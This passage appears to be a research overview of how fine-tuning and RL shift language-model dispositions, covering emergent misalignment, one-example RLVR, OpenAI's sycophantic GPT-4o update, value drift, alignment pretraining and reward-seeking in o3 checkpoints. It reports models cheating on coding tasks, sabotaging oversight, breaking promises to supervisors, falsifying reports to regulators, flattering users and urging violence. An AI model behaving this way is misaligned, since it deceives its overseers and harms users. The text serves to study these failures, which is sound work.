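### Trait Selection Decomposition

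Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. Teun van der Weij and three colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, developed TSD with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organization Redwood Research. They report verifying it empirically across several RL pipelines.

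Debates about whether RL will produce misaligned models rest mostly on qualitative arguments, and the researchers want a common measure for comparing and testing them. If a developer can identify the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, it can act on that pressure instead of training the trait away afterwards. The Apollo authors add that their broader judgments about how much this work will reduce AI risk don't necessarily reflect the views of their coauthors or the other institutions.

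Two runs that use the same amount of compute can put very different pressures on one trait, as the hint experiment demonstrated. A developer using a framework of this kind therefore also has to look at which responses the rewards favored and what else those responses had in common.

### Traits have to be named

Using the Price equation requires choosing a trait and a way to score it. The selection term for flattery gives no information about deception, whereas a small KL distance limits the change in every trait at once.

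Researchers don't have to choose all the traits before training. Each response has a factor ω that is the same whichever trait is being scored, so researchers can score one set of sampled responses for any number of traits. Soubki and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every update and made their measurements later. A developer that kept such copies could find out when a newly discovered kind of misbehavior began to spread. Screening thousands of traits this way would turn up some apparent changes that are due to chance, so researchers would need to check any finding on fresh responses.

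The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of trait. In the hint experiment, a test that used only correct hints could not have distinguished a sycophantic model from one that had become good at arithmetic.

### Estimates are noisy

Like KL distance, the selection term has to be estimated from samples, which here are responses from the old model. This works well when the old and new models are similar. In the simulated policy, estimates from at least 64 samples per update ended within about half a percentage point of the true change in the trait, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

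When the models differ more, a few responses with very large ω can dominate the average. Suppose a researcher treated Run A as a single step and drew 512 answers to medical questions from the base model. About five would contain the warning, and each would count 90 times. The true rise is 89 points, but the estimate would have a standard error of about 40.

Soubki and colleagues had this problem when they trained all layers and measured every third update to save compute. For the first three updates, their 512 samples were only as informative as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The average of ω, which should be 1, was 0.26 in one run. When they checked the results with fresh responses from both models, the signs did not change for the feature that selection and transmission had pushed in opposite directions. But for one of the unrelated features, the original estimate of selection in one run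 was slightly positive, and the direct measurement was clearly negative.

These difficulties are greatest for the traits that safety researchers most want to detect. If a model deceives its users once in 10,000 responses, 512 samples will usually contain no deception, and the estimated selection term will then be zero even if an update has made deception ten times as common.

### Why one update changes other responses

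The Price equation accounts for a change after it has happened. Researchers need the updated model to calculate ω, and with that model they could simply measure the trait again. The equation also lets them divide each update's change into selection and transmission. Soubki and colleagues state that it doesn't forecast where training will lead.

Reinforcing one response also changes the probability of many that the model never tried, because all of a neural network's responses depend on the same parameters. The estimate based on average advantage left this out, since it assumed that each response's probability rises or falls according to its own reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which analyzes how RLVR can make a model's strategies collapse into one, includes this effect in its equation. A response's probability changes in proportion to the sum of other responses'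 advantages, each multiplied by a number that expresses how strongly training on one response affects the other. These numbers contain most of the useful information about generalization, and they differ between models and change during training.

Generalization from other tasks can change a trait by a large amount. In nearly every RL run of the puzzle experiments, the model learned to switch tools on either all nine test obstacles or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. From successes on different obstacles, it had learned a general rule to try the other tool after the usual one fails. The Price equation still holds for that obstacle, because ω was enormous for responses that had been very improbable. But no one could have anticipated the change from the rewards on that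 obstacle or from a modest sample of responses to it.

A trait that helps across many kinds of task may gain most from such spillover. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this idea, because in it even a trait that starts out very unlikely comes to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The example trait is reasoning about how to obtain reward. However, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested an open model and could not reproduce an earlier finding of reward-seeking after RL.

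Predictions of how training one trait will change a real model's other traits are still poor. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, then measured how all the others changed. They invited people to predict the results and scored each entry by how well it ranked the changes. A score of 0 meant no useful information, and the best possible score was about 0.85. Quine, the winning entry, scored 0.36 when the organizers ignored its blank predictions, but only 0.28 when they counted the blanks as predictions of no change. By the second count, an entry based on human psychology led with 0.30. Forecasters can therefore do better than chance, but they miss most of the pattern, including the surprising cases of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow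 fault makes a model misbehave broadly.

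## Cheap fine-tuning runs with large effects on behavior

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment with a fine-tuning run about the size of Run A. They released the result in February 2025 and an extended journal version in January 2026. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

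On new programming requests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight such questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, a grading model judged 20% of its answers misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman.

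OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but the size cancels out when we divide SFT compute by pretraining compute. If the SFT examples average 500 tokens and GPT-4o was pretrained on 10 trillion, like the example base model, each pass over the SFT data uses about one three-millionth as much compute as pretraining.

The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for purposes such as teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The two insecure-code datasets had nearly the same answers and took nearly the same compute to train on, so the broad misalignment depended on what the answers implied about the assistant giving them.

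The effect also depends on the model and the test. It was nearly absent in weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Asking for answers as Python code, which resembles the training data, raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

### Matched runs on four open models

The strongest evidence from 2026 is in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues. They trained four open-weight models in a single pass over 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Each run had a control run that differed only in using good advice from the same field. They then sampled 30 answers to each of the same eight questions.

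Their LoRA training took about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, because frozen parameters need no derivatives of their own. At an assumed 500 tokens per example, the runs compare as follows:

| Model | FLOP per run | Misaligned after harmful advice | Misaligned after good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 21–27% | 0–0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 23–27% | 0–0.4% |
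| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 17–28% | 0–0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 25–35% | 0% |

The ranges cover the three fields. The two runs in each pair used practically the same compute, yet only one produced a broadly misaligned model, so FLOP alone could not predict the difference.

The shift is also large in bits of selection. Suppose the true rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on good advice is 0.4%, or one in 240. Each misaligned answer then represents about 8 bits, and a model that gives such answers 35% of the time averages 2.8 bits per question. Run B, which used hundreds of thousands of times as much compute, averages 1.1 bits on its own problems. The experiment is limited because the researchers used a single random seed and had a language model grade the answers.

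Even when fine-tuning has broad effects, it doesn't change all traits equally. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%.

### Very small adapters

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters, and also with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 14,000 matrix, such an adapter would have 19,000 trainable parameters. That is far more than the 13 that were enough to improve a model's math, but a tiny part of a network with billions.

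Shrinking the adapter saves little compute, because every token still passes through the whole network. The adapter's influence also depends on a scaling factor that multiplies its output without changing the FLOP count. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) set this factor to 256 in *An Emergent Mirage* when they reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested Turner and colleagues' adapters on a coin flip like the one Marks and colleagues used, a task absent from the adapters' training data. In this test, ordinary post-trained models lean toward predicting a harmless request from the user. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained on reckless sports or financial advice reversed that preference. On Qwen2.5-14B, rank-1 adapters removed about half of it, and rank-32 adapters removed far more. The largest model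 tested, with 32 billion parameters, changed the least.

A larger adapter can also narrow the effect of fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code with adapters of rank 1 to 64. As the rank rose, broad misalignment fell close to zero while insecure code became more common. The paper suggests that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill, so training instead strengthens a harmful character already in the model that also writes bad code. The smaller models did not show this pattern, so the number of trained parameters is no better than compute as a general guide to these effects.

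### Reinforcement learning on one math problem

RLVR can also produce a large change from very little data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75.2%.

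The run trained on a single problem, but each step sampled eight responses to each of 128 copies of it, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. If these averaged 1,000 tokens, a step took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at Run B's 10 FLOP per parameter per token. The model reached 74.0% after 1,860 steps, or 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is nearly 200 times Run A's compute, but only about 0.03% of pretraining compute if the model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens.

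Most of the gain can come much sooner. Trained on a different problem, from number theory, the model reached 64.0% after 20 steps, which took about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The longer run used 93 times as much compute and scored 10 points higher.

The researchers also varied the training signal for the sail problem. The dataset gives its answer as 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

| Training signal | Best MATH500 accuracy |
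|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Reward for the answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for the answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for the wrong answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725, which earned almost no rewards | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that favors varied output | 63.4% |

The run without a signal should have left the model unchanged at 36.0%, so differences of around 4 points may be noise. Most of the improvement didn't require any information about the right answer. The untrained model sometimes filled its response to a test problem with a repeated word and never gave an answer, and almost any training that made such failures less common raised its score. The training problem also mattered, since the correct reward still added about 10 points.

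### The objection from spurious rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 26.0 points from training on one example. Random rewards often produced no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

Something other than the random rewards must determine which behaviors training strengthens. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20% because that would take it past 100%, so the upper limit never affects it, while the lower limit still prevents large falls. Rewards that raise and lower probabilities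 equally often therefore make likely tokens more likely. In this model, they increased the share of responses that reasoned in computer code without running it from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards helped, but random ones gave no reliable improvement. They also found that the usual chat format had artificially lowered the base model's starting score.

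Memorization may not be the whole explanation. Chen (2026) argues in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can help without memorization, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

The one-example result also depends on model family. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem alone raised accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training it on all 1,209 problems reached only 43.2%, so the small gain wasn't due to a lack of data.

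Some of the gains come from where a model writes its answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, notes that in one-example training, a reward for format alone recovers most of the improvement. Lyu also rescored four pairs of base and RL-trained models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with common scoring programs, but only 4.0 points with a program that recognized answers in either the requested box or ordinary text. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the reported gain came from format.

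*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen math problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Such results need the same check. These objections substantially weaken the claim that one problem teaches a model mathematics. They weaken the claim that a small run can change behavior much less, because going from unusable answers to readable ones is a large change.

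### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

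Changing the weights in a combined reward can reverse the pressure on a trait. Suppose flattery lowers a response's score on the main reward by 0.1 and raises its score on user ratings by 0.3. If ratings have a weight of 20%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.02 (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3). At a weight of 30%, flattery raises it by 0.02. Training on the same number of rollouts would make flattery rarer at the 20% weight and more common at 30%. The accuracy of the hints had a similar effect in Soubki and colleagues' experiment.

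OpenAI doesn't say how much compute the GPT-4o update used, so we can't say that it used little. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year, each with new post-training, but it doesn't describe their size. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so there is no published measurement of the shift. Other tests and a small trial with users looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

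OpenAI attributes the change in the model's character to the mix of rewards and other adjustments, not to a larger training budget. The company also reduced much of the harm over a weekend, without any training, by editing the system prompt. These are the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation.

### Behavior the model already contains

One proposed mechanism is that pretraining has already taught the model the behavior, and fine-tuning only makes it more likely. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1-in-1,000 probability to a malicious character writing the assistant's answers. If a training answer is twice as likely from that character as from an ordinary assistant, ten such answers multiply the odds by 1,024 and make the two about equally likely. Gradient training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the example shows why a small amount of evidence can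 be enough. The mechanism also fits the control in which users asked for insecure code. An ordinary assistant would provide that code too, so the examples don't favor the malicious character.

Experiments with RL support this view. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect advice, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it couldn't have supplied a detailed description of a malicious character. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In some of its written reasoning, a trained model described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

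The differences between questions also support this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterward.

### One direction behind many outputs

A direction in a model's internal activity is a fixed pattern that the model can express more or less strongly. If many kinds of harmful answers depend on the same direction, a small update that strengthens it will change all of them.

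Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o and found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

Vetter and colleagues obtained an even larger effect in Gemma 3 27B without training the model. They raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning, by adding one feature associated with attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. This used no post-training compute, although someone had to train the sparse autoencoder that identified the feature.

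Randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the meaning of the feature mattered. But of the features the researchers chose for their meaning, only about a fifth worked, and the ones that fine-tuning changed most didn't reliably have the largest effects. Misalignment therefore doesn't work like a single switch. Wang and colleagues also found that different training data produced different mixtures of harmful behavior.

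*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested. Some researchers emphasize such characters, others the intent that the data implies, and others the training process. These explanations may overlap.

### Updates that add up

A small dataset can also have a large effect if its examples are consistent. If each of 6,000 examples moves the parameters by the same small distance in the same direction, the parameters end up 6,000 times that distance from where they started. If the directions are random, the same compute typically moves them only about 77 times that distance, the square root of 6,000.

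Wang and colleagues tested the effect of consistency by mixing correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Health advice caused mild misalignment when 25% of the answers were wrong, while code required 75%. Although most answers in that health dataset were correct, each probably changed the model less than an incorrect one did, because the model already gave good advice and had little to learn from them. Consistent with this, Rao and colleagues found smaller updates during training on safe financial advice than on risky financial advice.

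The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's measured misalignment was still zero. Small updates can therefore accumulate inside a network before ordinary tests detect any change.

### Attempts that failed or faded

These runs show that fine-tuning with little compute can change a model's behavior a lot. Other behaviors may take more compute to change, and papers tend to report the small runs that worked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) that found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes.

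The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the kind of data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues likewise found less than 1% misalignment after training GPT-4o on flawed human-written code and answers, once they excluded models that had become incoherent.

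In another of their runs, a model in the o3-mini family learned during RL to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. It did become more likely to sabotage oversight and to claim answers it had no tools to find, changes that testing for only one kind of side effect would have missed.

A little further fine-tuning can also largely reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but some other harmful behaviors didn't fully return to normal, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

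Rao and colleagues first saw an even faster recovery, within 40 examples, and the model then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Their data differed from OpenAI's, but the result is a good reason to check whether a small run has changed the model's disposition or only the length or style of its answers.

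In one-example RLVR, the weakest result came from a probability problem so difficult that the model almost never earned a reward. After 240 steps, the model's MATH500 accuracy rose by only 9 points, less than a third of the gain from most other problems. Training on the number-theory problem raised accuracy by 28 points in one-twelfth as many steps.

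## Expensive runs that leave most dispositions unchanged

Run B uses about 850,000 times as much compute as Run A, but none of its 10 million math and programming problems involves a question about immigration or a temptation to break a promise. The model's behavior on such matters may change little during the run. This is harder to demonstrate than the large effects of small runs, because a single striking change proves that a small run can do a lot, while showing that a large run left most dispositions unchanged requires evidence about a great many of them.

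### How a large run can miss a disposition

RL selects only among the responses a model gives, so no reward can favor one view of immigration if no rollout mentions immigration. The run might still shift the model's views through generalization, but the size of the budget does little to predict whether it will.

Rewards also can't select for or against a trait that every rollout shows, such as politeness in a model that writes all its solutions politely. Other traits vary without affecting the reward. Suppose half of Run B's solutions say "we" and half say "I", regardless of whether they are right. Pronoun and correctness will still correlate slightly by chance in each step, which pushes the model toward one pronoun. With 16,000 rollouts per step, a typical chance correlation is about 0.8% (1/√16,000), and its direction changes at random. Most of these pushes cancel, so over 10,000 steps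 they add up to only about 100 times a typical one. A trait that always accompanied a pass would get a full push in the same direction at every step. By this rough count, the choice of pronoun receives less than a ten-thousandth as much pressure.

Some of the compute in a large run may exert no optimization pressure, because it goes to groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. When a policy passes a problem 99% of the time, every rollout passes in 85% of the groups for that problem. Suppose the model always solves a fifth of Run B's problems and never solves another fifth. Rollouts on those problems would use 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 9% of pretraining compute, without producing any differences in reward to learn from. Longer rollouts also add compute without adding rewards.

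Even the ability that a run trains may depend little on the compute per step. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem, once on 10,000 problems that the base model often solved and once on 10,000 that it rarely solved. The two rollout counts usually reached about the same peak accuracy, although 64 rollouts take about 13 times as much compute per problem. Early in training, 5 rollouts gave more accuracy per FLOP.

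### Political and moral stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances through post-training. They used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

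SFT changed the stances quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps, so more than 90% of the compute had little further effect on this trait. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point but that of a supportive one by 15.

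The datasets differed in the same way. Of the examples relevant to the questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

The researchers then trained the models on human or AI preferences between pairs of responses. They compared PPO with two methods that learn from the pairs without a reward model, direct preference optimization (DPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). They concluded that this stage changed stances little or not at all, but their figures are less clear-cut. With one standard dataset, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20. Many of the other shifts were around 10 points.

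Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the stances moved so little because the preferred and rejected responses differed mainly in style. To test this, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. When the supportive response was always preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing response was always preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which had been rare after SFT, and PPO lowered support by 2 points.

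PPO generates its own responses and usually trains a critic, so it probably used at least as much compute as DPO here. The researchers attribute its small effect to the KL penalty, and stances moved further when they weakened it. The same data therefore produced a shift of 53 points or none, depending on the algorithm and its settings.

These runs were small. Assuming 500 tokens per response and three passes through the data, DPO on the new dataset took about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 3-billion-parameter model, less than five times Run A's compute. The experiment shows that preference training can leave a disposition unchanged when the preferred and rejected responses don't differ in it, but not that the same is true of RL at Run B's scale.

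Preference training can also change values that developers do care about. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training with DPO. They predicted the DPO changes fairly well without training the model, by comparing its internal activity on the preferred and rejected responses. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. The method used the content of the preference data and needed no FLOP count.

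There is some evidence from a much larger model that SFT, which usually takes less compute than the rest of post-training, sets many dispositions. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) attribute many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to SFT. They studied a version of Gemini that had received only SFT, and tested whether it expressed negative emotion, was confused about the date, or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing training examples that showed these traits often worked surprisingly badly. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different model write the answers did.

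Engels and Nanda point out that once developers have given a teacher model a behavior, for example through RL, they can pass it on more easily to later models. The SFT run that transfers the behavior may use little compute even if the RL run that created it used a lot. This complicates any attempt to credit a disposition to one training stage.

### Cognitive biases

Cognitive biases are a useful test because developers rarely train for or against them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested 32 of them, including the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. It scored most biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail meant to trigger the bias, using about 1,000 test cases per bias. A score of 1 means the full expected bias, 0 means no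 bias, and −1 means the full opposite bias.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own developers' instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's. They used three random seeds per combination and compared the resulting patterns of 32 scores. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned on two shared datasets supported the result.

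Fine-tuning still changed individual biases a great deal, although pretraining had more influence on the overall pattern. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On invalid arguments, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 before its original fine-tuning to 0.53 afterward, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. On valid arguments, OLMo's score fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50.

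The researchers fine-tuned the two main models with LoRA, without RL. If one of the OLMo runs used 300,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of Run B's compute. The results are consistent with the idea that pretraining supplies dispositions which later training brings out, but the runs used little compute and did affect the models.

### Dispositions from pretraining data

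*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the pretraining data and kept post-training the same. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One version saw ordinary web text, and another saw the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two saw ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in the documents for one version and misbehaved in those for the other.

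The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios involving deception, power seeking and similar behavior. One set of questions came mostly from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. A second set came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no synthetic documents for it.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
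|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through SFT on about 2 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With system-prompt instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions. The model trained on the documents about aligned AI did so 9% of the time.

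Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule. SFT processed about 4 billion tokens. If the preference responses averaged 500 tokens, SFT and DPO together used about 0.8% as much compute as pretraining. On its own, the result fits well with the argument that a small compute share means weak optimization pressure, since post-training used little compute and left a large difference in place.

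Training on the synthetic documents, about 5.5 billion tokens, took only slightly more compute than SFT but lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points. SFT changed the model pretrained on ordinary text far less. The researchers point out that the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, not deception or power seeking. This mismatch may explain both why SFT had less effect and why the model trained on documents about aligned AI became slightly more misaligned after post-training.

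Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, further evidence that the content and timing of training matter more than the amount. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what an agent would do. The post-training included no RL and used only about one seven-hundredth of Run B's compute. This study and the studies of stances and biases support the claim about expensive runs only by extrapolation.

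### Sparse changes to the parameters

Another argument for limited effects is based on how many parameters RL changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL updates only some of a model's parameters, even when the developer allows it to update all of them. If many parameters stay the same, it might seem that most dispositions do too.

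Numerical precision may explain part of the finding. Many models store their parameters in bfloat16, a number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighboring values are about 0.00006 apart. RL recipes often use a learning rate of about 0.000001, and the usual optimizers move a parameter by roughly that amount per step. At that rate, a parameter of 0.01 rounds to a new value only after about 30 steps in the same direction. At a learning rate ten times higher, which is common in SFT, it takes three or four steps.

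The effect of rounding depends on the training software. If the software keeps a more precise copy of each parameter, small changes build up there but may not show in the rounded version. Without that copy, rounding erases each small change and the parameter never moves. *The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding hides small updates and so makes the overall change look sparser than it is, but doesn't explain where the visible changes occur, because RL itself tends to concentrate its updates in certain parts of the network.

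The dispute matters less for dispositions than it might seem, because changing a few parameters can change behavior a lot. Training 13 parameters was enough to improve a model's math, and a small adapter on one matrix was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. An update that left 90% of the parameters unchanged could therefore still alter every answer the model gives.

### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

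RL aimed only at capabilities can also strengthen a disposition that developers don't want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was becoming a reward-seeker, which does what it believes its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

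Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers in which the grader scored one style of code higher while users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. They measured the model's reward-seeking by how much the two copies' code differed in the direction of the style each had been trained to believe the grader scored higher.

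They repeated this with three features of coding style and three rivals to the grader: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four tests used throughout the study, but smaller and less consistent on the other two.

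The researchers then tested the model's honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, and the early one did so well over 40% of the time. RL had made the behavior depend far more on what the model predicted would earn a reward, and an ordinary test of how often the model breaks promises might therefore have missed much of this change.

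A large run can change reward-seeking even when it leaves most other dispositions unchanged. A model can think about its grader on almost any task, it may do so in some rollouts and not in others, and doing so can raise its score. In support of the last point, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 earned less reward in training when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

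This is good evidence that an expensive run can change an important disposition as a side effect, but it comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI hasn't published that run's compute. The researchers also checked their method on models they trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the model trained to please users favored them over the grader.

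### The replication on Olmo 3

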